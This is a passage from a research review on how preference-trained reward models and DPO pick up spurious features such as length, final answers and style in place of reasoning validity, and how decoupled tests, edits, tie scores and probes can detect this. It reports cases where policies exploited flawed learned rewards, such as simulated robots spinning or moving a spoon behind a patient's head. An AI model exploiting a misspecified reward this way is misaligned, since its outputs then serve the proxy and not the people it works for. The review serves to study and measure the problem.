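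Moya and colleagues prove that the model "generically" gives a spurious feature some weight if winners and losers differ in it on average or if it is correlated with a core feature. A footnote defines "generically" as outside a set of cases with measure zero, and the proof gives exact cancellation as an exception. In the two-feature example, the exceptions form the line μ_s = 0.8μ_c. A line has no area, so a point picked at random from the plane will almost certainly not lie on it.

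A randomly chosen μ would almost never fall on the line, but μ comes from annotators' choices between solutions. If annotators judge by validity with Bradley–Terry noise, μ always falls on the line, whatever the correlation. Moya and colleagues say that their theory doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model because it depends only on the statistics of feature differences. That makes the theorem more general, but it leaves out how the labels arise, which determines whether the exception is rare or routine.

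Moya and colleagues' own experiments with linear models show the difference. Each used five core features, five spurious features and 10,000 comparisons, and ran for 15,000 steps. One version had no annotator. The experimenters drew the winner-minus-loser differences from a normal distribution whose mean they chose, and the spurious weights rose to the predicted level. In the second version, simulated annotators used both core and spurious features, and the model reproduced their reliance on both. In the third, the annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model on core features only, which is the case where the channels cancel. The spurious weights overshot the prediction and then drifted down. The researchers attribute this to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation. One would also expect a rise and then a fall if the first step raises the spurious weights and later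 steps remove them.

### What leaves a weight on length

**Biased labels.** The simplest departure is an annotator who gives some credit for length. Moya and colleagues still call length spurious in that case, because it shouldn't guide the policy. Strictly, though, such an annotator violates invariance, and the fitted model accurately reproduces their preference for length, which makes it wrong about validity.

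**Training that stops early.** With a step size of 1, each step of training in the example adds ½μ − ¼Σθ to the weights. They develop as follows (validity first, then length):

| Steps | Labels follow validity | Labels lean toward length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.45, 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.66, 0.14 | 0.55, 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.77, 0.03 | 0.61, 0.24 |
| No limit | 0.80, 0 | 0.62, 0.22 |

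Even when the labels follow validity exactly, the weight on length rises to 0.29 before falling. It falls slowly because validity and length point to different answers in only a few pairs. The remaining error shrinks by 45% per step in the direction where both weights rise together, but by only 5% per step in the direction where one rises and the other falls. A developer who stopped after five steps would have a model that relies on length, and adding comparisons without adding steps wouldn't change that.

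Developers do stop training early. For example, the Nemotron-Cascade reward model trained for only one pass through the comparisons. But one pass through a large dataset can involve many steps, so it is hard to say which row of the table real reward models resemble.

Early stopping may also explain a result that seems to contradict the cancellation. Moya and colleagues trained linear models on between 200 and 50,000 comparisons, using Bradley–Terry labels that depended only on core features, with a correlation of 0.75 between core and spurious features. With these labels, the spurious weights should have vanished, but accuracy on data with the spurious features reversed leveled off just below chance. However, the experiment capped the overall size of the weights at 1, and Moya and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to enforce such a cap. If the true weights were larger than that,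 the cap would have kept the model from reaching them and shifted its weights toward the direction of the first step. This could push accuracy below chance with five spurious features, if each tracked overall quality, but not with only one.

Fitting comparisons can reward an irrelevant feature when the noise model is wrong and the feature predicts which solution annotators choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators make fewer mistakes as the gap between two solutions widens. Suppose instead that their mistakes come from lapses of attention, so they choose the more valid solution 75% of the time, whether its validity score is higher by 1 or by 3. A weight on validity alone can't reproduce this pattern, because it would predict a higher rate for the larger gap.

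Suppose also that the more valid solution is always longer by exactly 1. A weight of ln 3, or 1.10, on length and 0 on validity gives the more valid solution a 75% probability of being chosen in every pair, which fits the choices perfectly. The model then judges by length alone, although no annotator considered it. Length fits better than validity here because the length difference, like the rate at which annotators chose the more valid solution, is the same however large the gap in validity.

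The effect weakens but doesn't disappear when length is a less reliable guide. If the more valid solution is longer in nine pairs out of ten and shorter by the same amount in the tenth, the linearized weights are 0.30 on validity and 0.33 on length. When the less valid solution is longer, this model still ranks pairs with a validity gap of 3 correctly, but it ranks pairs with a gap of 1 incorrectly.

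With one core feature, fitting rewards length only when choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model and the average gap in length doesn't grow in proportion to the gap in validity. If choices followed the model, the true weights would fit best regardless of how length was distributed. If the average gap in length grew in proportion to the gap in validity, the channels would cancel regardless of the annotators' error rate.

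Comparisons of reasoning chains may well combine a feature that predicts only the winner with errors from inattention. A final answer is either right or wrong, and a solution with one bad step can end in the same wrong answer as a solution with five. In datasets where the chosen solution is right and the rejected one wrong, the answer therefore predicts which solution won but not by how much. People reading long solutions also plausibly make mistakes when their attention lapses.

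**Features that always differ together.** Moya and colleagues also give an example in which the two responses in every comparison differ by the same amount on one core feature and on the spurious feature. The true weights are 0.1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one. No comparison can separate the two features' effects, so any pair of weights that adds up to 0.1 fits equally well, and training that starts from zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05. The theorem excludes this case by requiring Σ to be invertible. The pencil problem with only solutions A and B is the same situation.

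### Accurate labels and unlimited data

Thornley and colleagues argue that training on comparisons makes models care about every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. They "stack the deck" in the developer's favor by granting a linear utility function, imperfect correlations between core and spurious features, unlimited data, and labels that never favor the worse option. They also assume that the weights are unlikely to change dramatically in training. Even under these assumptions, they say, the model will put some weight on spurious features.

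These assumptions don't quite imply that conclusion. A Bradley–Terry annotator sometimes picks the worse response, so labels that are always correct don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the cancellation argument above doesn't apply. The weight on length can still cancel in another way. Suppose validity and length are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, the more valid solution always wins, and the data are unlimited. Winners then lead by about 0.80 on validity and 0.64 on length, which gives linearized weights of 1.60 on validity and 0 on length.

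Perfect labels also make the assumption that score differences stay small harder to justify. If validity alone predicts every choice, raising its weight always lowers the full loss, so the weight would keep growing for as long as training continued. The weight the model learns for length then depends on when training stops as well as on the labels.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, published later in 2026, Moya and colleagues argue that more comparisons from the same distribution can't remove the reliance, because both channels depend only on that distribution. This is true of any weight that would remain with unlimited data, but the channels can cancel and leave no such weight. In that case, a weight on length in a small sample is only estimation error, and more data from the same source removes it.

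At the start of training, a model picks up every feature that differs on average between preferred and rejected responses. It loses the spurious ones only if training goes on long enough and the labels meet fairly demanding conditions. Labels from people who tire, skim and know the answer are unlikely to meet those conditions exactly, so it is reasonable to expect the model to keep relying on spurious features to some extent, which has to be measured empirically.

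### The neural-network check

Moya and colleagues also tested whether reliance on spurious features persists in a neural network, which has no single weight for length that someone could inspect. They gave each item a hidden quality and generated ten core features and eleven spurious ones from it. A fixed random network mixed these features together, so the model being trained never saw them separately. Simulated annotators chose between items according to the Bradley–Terry model applied to the hidden quality. The team trained on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs for eight passes through the data, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

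They then tested the network on pairs in which the spurious features pointed the other way. Its accuracy was about 25%, half what guessing would give, and it stayed there as the training data grew 64-fold. In a related measurement, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they opposed it. These figures are for training without ties, which the paper proposes adding as a remedy.

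The result is much worse than the slight lean in the two-feature example would produce, probably because one of the spurious features, which the paper calls a shortcut, tracked quality more closely than the core features did. Each of the ten core features measured quality with noise of standard deviation 1.0. If their errors are independent, their average has noise of about 0.32. The shortcut had noise of only 0.15, so any method that predicted the labels well would have used it.

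The same thing happens with two features. Suppose annotators judge validity perfectly well, with Bradley–Terry noise and a true weight of 0.80, and pay no attention to length. But suppose the model can only read validity with as much noise as signal. Winners still lead by 0.40 on the noisy reading and by 0.32 on length. The variance of the reading is now 2, however, so the equations become

$$2\,\theta_c + 0.8\,\theta_s = 0.80, \qquad 0.8\,\theta_c + \theta_s = 0.64$$

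and the weights are 0.21 on the reading of validity and 0.47 on length. That is more than enough to push accuracy below chance if the correlation reverses. The people in this example did nothing wrong, and invariance holds for their choices. The model relies on length because length helps it guess the part of validity that it can't read.

So the experiment shows reliance on irrelevant features that persists with more data. It doesn't test the case in which the channels cancel, which would require the model to detect the core features as clearly as the annotators do. For reasoning, the model's weaker detection of those features may be the most important difference from that case. A reward model can measure a solution's length almost exactly, and it can often check the final answer more easily than whether each step follows from the previous ones. Better annotators wouldn't correct the resulting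 reliance on length and final answers unless the comparisons also included enough pairs in which length and the right answer favor the less valid solution.

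## When neural networks rely on the shortcut

A reward model may rely on length when length is easier to measure than validity. How much it does so depends on how well length predicts the preferred response, how much harder validity is to learn, how many pairs contradict the shortcut, and what the model learned to represent during pretraining. Researchers have studied all four factors, though mostly on responses other than reasoning chains.

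### How well the spurious feature predicts the winner

Since any feature that predicts the winner can lower DPO's loss, as Moya and colleagues point out, it helps to measure how often someone could name the winner from one feature alone. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate this for a cheap way of building comparisons without annotators. The developer takes every preferred response from a larger model and every rejected one from a smaller model of the same family. If a share *p*_L of the larger model's responses have some feature, and a share *p*_S of the smaller model's do, the accuracy of guessing from that feature is

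$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_L - p_S \rvert$$

Suppose the larger model puts headings in 80% of its solutions and the smaller one in 20%. The rule "choose the solution with headings" is right in the 64% of pairs where only the larger model's solution has them, and wrong in the 4% where only the smaller model's does. In the other 32%, either both solutions have headings or neither does, so the choice is random and right half the time. Overall, the rule is right 80% of the time. The difference in how often the two models use headings is a source of mean bias, and more pairs from the same two models won't shrink it.

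An average over the whole dataset can hide such a gap. If half the pairs are code, and the smaller model is the one that tends to use headings there, the rule's overall accuracy is 50%. But headings still predict the winner 80% of the time in mathematics, and their absence does so equally well in code. A network that can tell the two subjects apart can learn both rules.

Curci and colleagues then trained OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with DPO. Training on its original dataset, in which a language-model judge ranked responses from many models, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on data from fixed pairs of models lowered the average by 0.14 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems scored by final answer, the original dataset raised the score by 6.29 points and the fixed-pair data raised it by 0.50. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of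 the fixed pair, because the two kinds of data also differed in how the winner was chosen. But adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tested, which supports their explanation.

### How a slight imbalance becomes a consistent preference

Annotators rarely favor a spurious feature as strongly as a fixed pair of models can. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public dataset that many open reward models train on. When only one response used a list format, it won 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

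They then tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork data, for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest of the content. They also had the plain version rewritten, so that traces of rewriting would not identify the exaggerated one. Three people judged each pair.

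Models preferred the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

The results differed across the five features. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but people preferred them about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer less often than people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it much more often, 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

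These rates record which answer scored higher but ignore the size of the difference. A 54.4% win rate corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of only ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. But if two answers differed only in jargon, a reward model that gave jargon this small weight would prefer the answer with more of it every time. Part of the difference between the reward models and the people may therefore come from the models applying a slight preference every time. This can't explain all of it, because people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated features.

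The questions were ordinary chat questions, such as "What are the health benefits of exercise?" It is still unknown whether jargon would also sway a reward model that compares two proofs.

### Training on 10% and 90% spurious data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the correlation by training Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples followed a spurious pattern. They compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one, and with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from responses marked individually as good or bad.

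Two of the nine datasets contained worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each with a spurious pattern. In one, the correct solutions contained a word such as "the", "number" or "in", and the rejected ones didn't. In the other, every correct answer was between 1 and 5. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on a broader test, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Word pattern, 10% | Word pattern, 90% | Narrow answers, 10% | Narrow answers, 90% |
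|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.1 | 56.7 | 53.8 | 64.3 |
| DPO | 77.5 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.0 | 75.1 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are relatively robust in mathematics, and suggest that comparing responses teaches models to distinguish more sharply between correct and incorrect steps. DPO and KTO score higher than SFT throughout, but most of their lead is already there at 10%, so the spurious pattern can't be the main reason for it. The researchers emphasize the change from 10% to 90%, and by that measure SFT did better on narrow answers, gaining 10.5 points while KTO lost 4.9.

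DPO and KTO may also have kept their accuracy partly because their training settings changed the original models less. They went through the data once, while SFT went through it three times, with a step size about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's.

The word pattern is also a weak test of reliance. A model that learned to put "the" in every solution could still get the right answers, so its accuracy wouldn't fall. The test scored final answers, so it couldn't detect a change in the validity of the steps. One published training pair suggests that the labels may have had little to do with validity. Both solutions correctly find that a girl has 20 baseball cards left. The preferred one then divides by 20, as the problem asks, while the rejected one says this division is needed but doesn't do it.

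Elsewhere, the spurious data greatly reduced accuracy. In one question-answering dataset, the preferred response in every spurious example was "no answer". Raising the share of spurious examples from 10% to 90% reduced SFT's accuracy from 46.5% to 10.8%, KTO's from 30.7% to 20.0% and DPO's from 30.9% to 28.4%. The accuracy of KTO and DPO, the preference methods, fell less than SFT's, but it was also lower to begin with.

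### Shortcuts that are easier to learn than validity

A model can read a solution's length or final answer directly, but to detect that solution B skips the subtraction, it has to relate B's steps to the problem and to each other.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a very simple case of this difference. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label. The third number is a shortcut because it agrees with the label in most examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. A network with a single hidden layer starts from small random weights and learns from a stream of fresh examples.

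At the start, training pushes every hidden unit directly toward the third number, because that number predicts the label by itself. It pushes a unit toward XOR only to the extent that the unit's random weights already combine the first two numbers usefully. This second push is weaker by a factor of roughly √*d*, or about 100 if each example has *d* = 10,000 numbers. Both features then grow by compounding, so the shortcut's early lead becomes very large.

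The shortcut's lead also slows the learning of XOR. As in the linear analysis, examples push less on the weights as the network fits them better. Once the shortcut classifies an example correctly with 99% confidence, the example pushes one fiftieth as hard as it did at the start. Such examples could have taught the network XOR, but they now have little effect because the shortcut already fits them.

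LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if few enough examples contradict the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails. This happens with about as much data as would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a related result about the early stages of training. If β_s is the strength of the spurious feature, β_c the strength of the core feature, and α the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, the network learns the spurious feature first when

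$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

If the spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples, it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature for a network to rely on it. At 75% agreement it must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not strictly define "strength", so nobody can yet assign numbers to the strengths of length and validity. They illustrate the effect with bird photographs in which the background usually matches the species. A network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

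Neither proof covers anything close to a language model. One concerns a network with a single hidden layer, and the other a regime in which training behaves almost linearly. Both assume that training starts from random weights, whereas a reward model starts from a network that has been trained on a great deal of text and may already have some representation of validity. Reward models are also trained on pairs instead of single labeled examples, but this is a smaller difference because the loss has the same form. The proofs make it plausible that an easy shortcut can keep a network from learning validity even when the data contain enough information to learn it, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

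### An early demonstration with simulated robots

Experiments had shown the problem before these proofs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on up to 52,326 comparisons between recordings of simulated robots. The preferences came from a known formula, so the researchers could check what each reward model had missed. They then trained robots to maximize the learned rewards.

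| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot's joints moved slightly faster in recordings with high reward, and the trained robot folded its arm and spun. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint speed, greatly improved the result. Larger reward models didn't reliably help.

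The scratching task shows that a reward model can fail when the core feature is hard to compute. A proper scratch means touching the right spot, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the information it needed to determine this, yet it failed even with more data and perfect labels. Its performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. A reward model for reasoning may have a similar problem, since it receives every word of the solution but no input that directly indicates whether the reasoning is valid.

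Errors in the preferences made the problem worse, often without lowering test accuracy. Hiding a core feature also made it worse. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%.

In the main feeding experiment, the reward model learned the wrong rule for a feature that did matter. It should have favored a small distance between the spoon and the mouth in either direction, but it learned to favor a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, even when that value is negative. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the patient from the front, where the two rules agree. Few if any showed a spoon behind the head, so almost nothing in the data contradicted the mistaken rule. The trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's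 head.

### Pairs that contradict the shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires the share of contradicting examples to shrink toward zero as *d* grows. If the share stays constant, the outcome can change. A network that uses only the shortcut fits the data best when its confidence matches the shortcut's reliability, for example 90% if 10% of examples contradict the shortcut. Above that level, the contradicting examples reduce the shortcut's weight, while the remaining errors continue to move the network toward XOR.

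In a simplified version with one hidden unit, the examples' combined push toward XOR is 0.5 at the start of training. By this point it has fallen to 2λ(1 − λ), where λ is the share of examples that contradict the shortcut. That is 0.18 if λ is 10% and 0.02 if it is 1%. XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut in both cases, but by the paper's formula it takes between four and five times as long with 1% as with 10%.

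LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated the full network. In the training run they plot, with 100 numbers per example and 10% of the examples contradicting the shortcut, XOR remained heavily suppressed. When more of the examples contradicted the shortcut, some hidden units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, and the network could eventually classify correctly both the examples that fit the shortcut and those that contradicted it.

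Whether a network relies on the shortcut also depends partly on chance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with misleading patterns. In one, an agent carrying a glass of water has to cross a row of lava to reach a goal, and the water settles whenever the agent stops. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, still water predicts success. Across five random seeds, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.70 with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues attribute such variation mainly to how often a reward model learned the wrong goal. A single successful training run is therefore weak evidence that the data rule out a shortcut.

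A reward model can also fit contradicting pairs by memorizing them, without changing its general rule. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this on two collections of human preferences about chat responses, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs). They trained the same small reward model on 25 subsets of each collection, with each pair in 20 subsets and absent from 5. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that the model gives to the human choice after training with the pair, minus the average after training without it. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

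High scores were rare because the models handled most pairs well without having seen them. In PRISM, the pairs with high scores tended to be those where people had preferred a very short response, sometimes a single word. In both collections, the models learned to prefer longer and more complex responses, applied that preference to new pairs, and had to memorize the exceptions. Similarly, they favored responses that did what the user asked and memorized cases where people had preferred a refusal.

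If this happens with reasoning, a few examples in which a short valid solution is preferred to a long invalid one might teach the model little beyond those examples. The training loss would fall, but the model would still prefer longer solutions to new problems.

The models also memorized incidental patterns from how the data were collected. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, and which model wrote a response influenced the results more than any other single factor. In Community, the models memorized preferences from people with less formal education, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this.

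The other main finding is that much of the reward models' memorization was of easy pairs, in which people strongly preferred one response. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training objective used the strength of each person's preference. But the same pattern appeared in Community, where the model received no such information.

These results are associations between features and memorization, and each held-out estimate is based on only five models. A smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

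### What the pretrained model already represents

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. They used the models to score many possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". In earlier work, some of the same researchers had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preferences. The one built on Llama ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, and the one built on Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest.

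The original pretrained models already showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to these words, before any training on comparisons. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the effect appeared again and was "surprisingly durable" as they increased the amount of preference data. Across 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

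The study used one-word answers about values, so it provides no direct evidence about validity. But it does show that a reward model's preferences depend partly on its base model as well as on the comparisons used to train it. A base model that strongly associates polished writing with correct reasoning would presumably need more pairs that contradict this association than one that doesn't. Pretraining could also help if it gives the model a representation of validity that is nearly as easy to use as length. The XOR network had to learn its core feature from scratch, but a modern reward model may not have to.

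### Preferences that survive paraphrase

Some evidence suggests that reward models depend less on surface wording than the studies above might imply. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of responses that differ in whether they meet a particular user's needs, then had a language model paraphrase every response, changing vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. Across six reward models, accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. If the models had relied on characteristic phrases in the preferred responses, their accuracy should have fallen further.

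Stable accuracy doesn't mean that the model's preferences all stayed the same, because it could reverse its preference on many pairs and get as many newly right as newly wrong. Paraphrasing also leaves some spurious features largely in place. For example, a response that covers more points than the other will probably still be longer after paraphrasing. A paraphrase of solution C would still add boxes to pencils and end in 13, so a reward model that relies only on the answer would pass the paraphrase test.

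Style also gives a model some information about which response is preferred. Simple classifiers that saw only function words, or only measures such as length and punctuation, identified the preferred response 61% to 65% of the time. The reward models did so 60% to 68% of the time on the original responses. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that the reward models used style, but the similar figures don't show that they did, since only the classifiers had trained on this dataset.

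The following table brings the conditions together. Only the first has a direct test on worked solutions, and that test scored their answers.

| Condition | Effect on reliance on the shortcut | Evidence | Shown on reasoning chains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature predicts the winner more strongly | Usually increases it, but accuracy in mathematics barely changed in most tests | Curci and colleagues; Shuieh and colleagues; Bharadwaj and colleagues | Partly: worked solutions scored by final answer, along with chat and other tasks |
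| The spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature | Increases it, especially early in training | LaBonte and Muthukumar; Fazla and Hashemi; Tien and colleagues | No: lists of numbers, photographs and robot movements |
| More examples contradict the shortcut | Decreases it, unless the model memorizes them as exceptions | LaBonte and Muthukumar; Verhoeven and colleagues | No: lists of numbers and chat responses |
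| The pretrained model already favors a feature | Probably increases reliance on that feature | Christian and colleagues | No: one-word answers about values |
| Preferences contain errors, or the model can't observe a core feature | Increases it | Tien and colleagues | No: robot movements |

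## Which tests could show that a model learned validity

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out comparisons, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. High agreement with the annotators on these comparisons is weak evidence that the model learned validity, because a shortcut that worked on the training data also works on them.

Suppose a test has 1,000 held-out pairs. In 950 of them, only the valid chain reaches the right answer. In the other 50, both chains reach the right answer but only one is valid. A judge that checks only answers gets all 950 right and guesses on the rest, so it scores 97.5% on average. A judge that checks validity and is right 92% of the time scores lower, so the test ranks the judge that ignores validity first. The ranking reverses on the 50 pairs with two right answers, where the answer checker averages 50% and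 the validity checker still scores 92%.

The validity judge would come first only if more than 16% of the pairs had two right answers. But a developer who reports those pairs separately doesn't need that many. Even with 50 of them, the margins of error are about 14 points for the answer checker and 8 for the validity judge, small enough to tell the two apart.

Tien and colleagues showed in robot experiments that a reward model can do well on held-out pairs and still produce a policy that fails. Accuracy on data from a different distribution seems to predict the policy's success better. In one set of simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between this accuracy and the success of the trained policy.

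### Breaking the correlation

A decoupled test removes or reverses the correlation between the core feature and the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues did both with a language model they trained to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with quality in the training data. After standard DPO, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on data like the training data, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed.

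The model had therefore learned something about the core features, because otherwise its accuracy on the reversed pairs would have fallen below 50%. It had also relied heavily on the other features, and held-out accuracy showed neither fact.

Moya and colleagues also use a "spurious gap", which is accuracy on pairs where the spurious features favor the better response minus accuracy on pairs where they favor the worse one. A judge that ignores those features has a gap of zero, but so does a judge that guesses, so a small gap is encouraging only if accuracy is high on both kinds of pair. A large gap could also arise because the pairs where the features favor the worse response are harder. Having people judge the same pairs helps check for this.

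If both chains of reasoning in a pair reach the right answer, a model can't use the answer to tell which chain is valid. Another test reverses the correlation between validity and right answers by pairing a valid chain that reaches a wrong answer, such as the one that starts from a false population for Texas, with an invalid chain that reaches the right answer. A judge of overall quality could reasonably prefer the invalid chain for its right answer, so this second test is fair only to a judge that is supposed to score validity alone.

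Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of mathematical solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning. They took sound solutions and broke each one in one of four ways: they deleted a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or had a language model write a circular argument for the same answer. As controls, they added sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers. Without the sound solutions, a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

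Building a decoupled test can introduce new shortcuts. A solution with a missing step is shorter, so a judge that favors longer solutions would mark it down for its length rather than for the missing step. The circular arguments may differ in style from the original solutions because a language model wrote them. A test should therefore balance length and style, as well as the answer, across the valid and invalid chains.

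### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct method is to edit a single feature of a solution and score it again. *DynaCF* (2026) describes this for surface features. It keeps the rejected response fixed and rewrites the preferred one to neutralize its formatting, verbosity or tone without changing the content. It then records how much the score gap changed and whether the preference flipped. For example, if the preferred response scored 0.4 higher than the rejected one with its headings and 0.1 lower without them, the gap changed by 0.5 and the preference flipped.

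*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests whether a reward model favors a feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the model favors the feature, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. Seeing both changes is better evidence than seeing only one.

The main problem is that nobody can change exactly one feature of a text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical questions to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

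Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a harmless one that changes about as many words. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of medical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The comparison can still reveal a real effect, such as a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. *BiasReducer* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of a rewrite that changes verbosity or the number of emojis.

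A test of validity needs edits that break the reasoning and change nothing else. In solution A of the pencil problem, one could change the first 39 to 36, so that the solution reads "48 − 9 = 36" but then divides 39 by 3. The answer, length and layout stay the same. As a control, one could change "left" to "remaining", which doesn't affect the reasoning. If the score falls by 0.9 after the first edit and by 0.1 after the second, the error accounts for about 0.8 of the 0.9 drop.

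Even that result would show only that the judge detects bad arithmetic. Solution B has correct arithmetic but skips a step. The edits therefore have to cover many kinds of invalid step, including omissions, unsupported assumptions and conclusions that are consistent with the earlier steps but don't follow from them. It is also important to test edits that keep the reasoning valid. For example, a judge of validity should give solution A about the same score after someone pads it with harmless filler.

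### Score gaps on ties

Moya and colleagues turn this second check into a single number in *Selective Tie Learning*. They take tied pairs, whose responses are equally good but differ in spurious features. A judge that relied only on core features would score both responses in each pair equally. Moya and colleagues therefore measure spurious reliance by the average squared score gap, which they call counterfactual energy:

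$$E_{\mathrm{cf}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n^2$$

Here *m*ₙ is the score gap on tie *n*. Squaring keeps gaps in opposite directions from canceling. A judge with gaps of 1 and −1 on two ties has an average gap of 0 but an energy of 1.

In the earlier linear example with weights of 0.62 on validity and 0.22 on length, the average squared gap is 0.66 on ordinary pairs and 0.05 on ties that vary in length as much as ordinary pairs. When the correlation was 0.95, the same small lean in the labels moved the weights to 0.02 and 0.82. The average squared gap is then 0.71 on ordinary pairs and 0.67 on ties, so nearly all of the judge's scoring comes from length.

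The comparison with ordinary pairs is necessary because the energy depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score quadruples the energy without changing which responses the judge prefers. A judge that gave every response the same score would have an energy of zero but could not tell better responses from worse ones.

The measure also depends on the tied responses being equal in quality. A reader commenting on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that developers can't observe quality itself, only whether a response still looks good after a careful check. If they mistake polish for validity during that check, they will label two equally polished chains a tie even when one is invalid. The measure would then miss a reliance on polish, and it would penalize a judge that correctly preferred the valid chain. Ties also reveal reliance only on features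 that differ between the two responses. Moya and colleagues made some of their ties by deleting emojis from a response, and those ties can show how much a model relies on emojis but not on length.

### Looking inside the judge

These tests use only the judge's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads a solution. They can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property such as validity from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe predicts the property accurately for new solutions, the activations contain information about it.

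Sun and colleagues used GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model, to judge solutions. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of each solution, before it began its evaluation. On solutions that the model went on to judge correctly, the probe distinguished valid from invalid reasoning with about 89% accuracy. On invalid solutions that the model judged valid, the probe's accuracy was below 50%.

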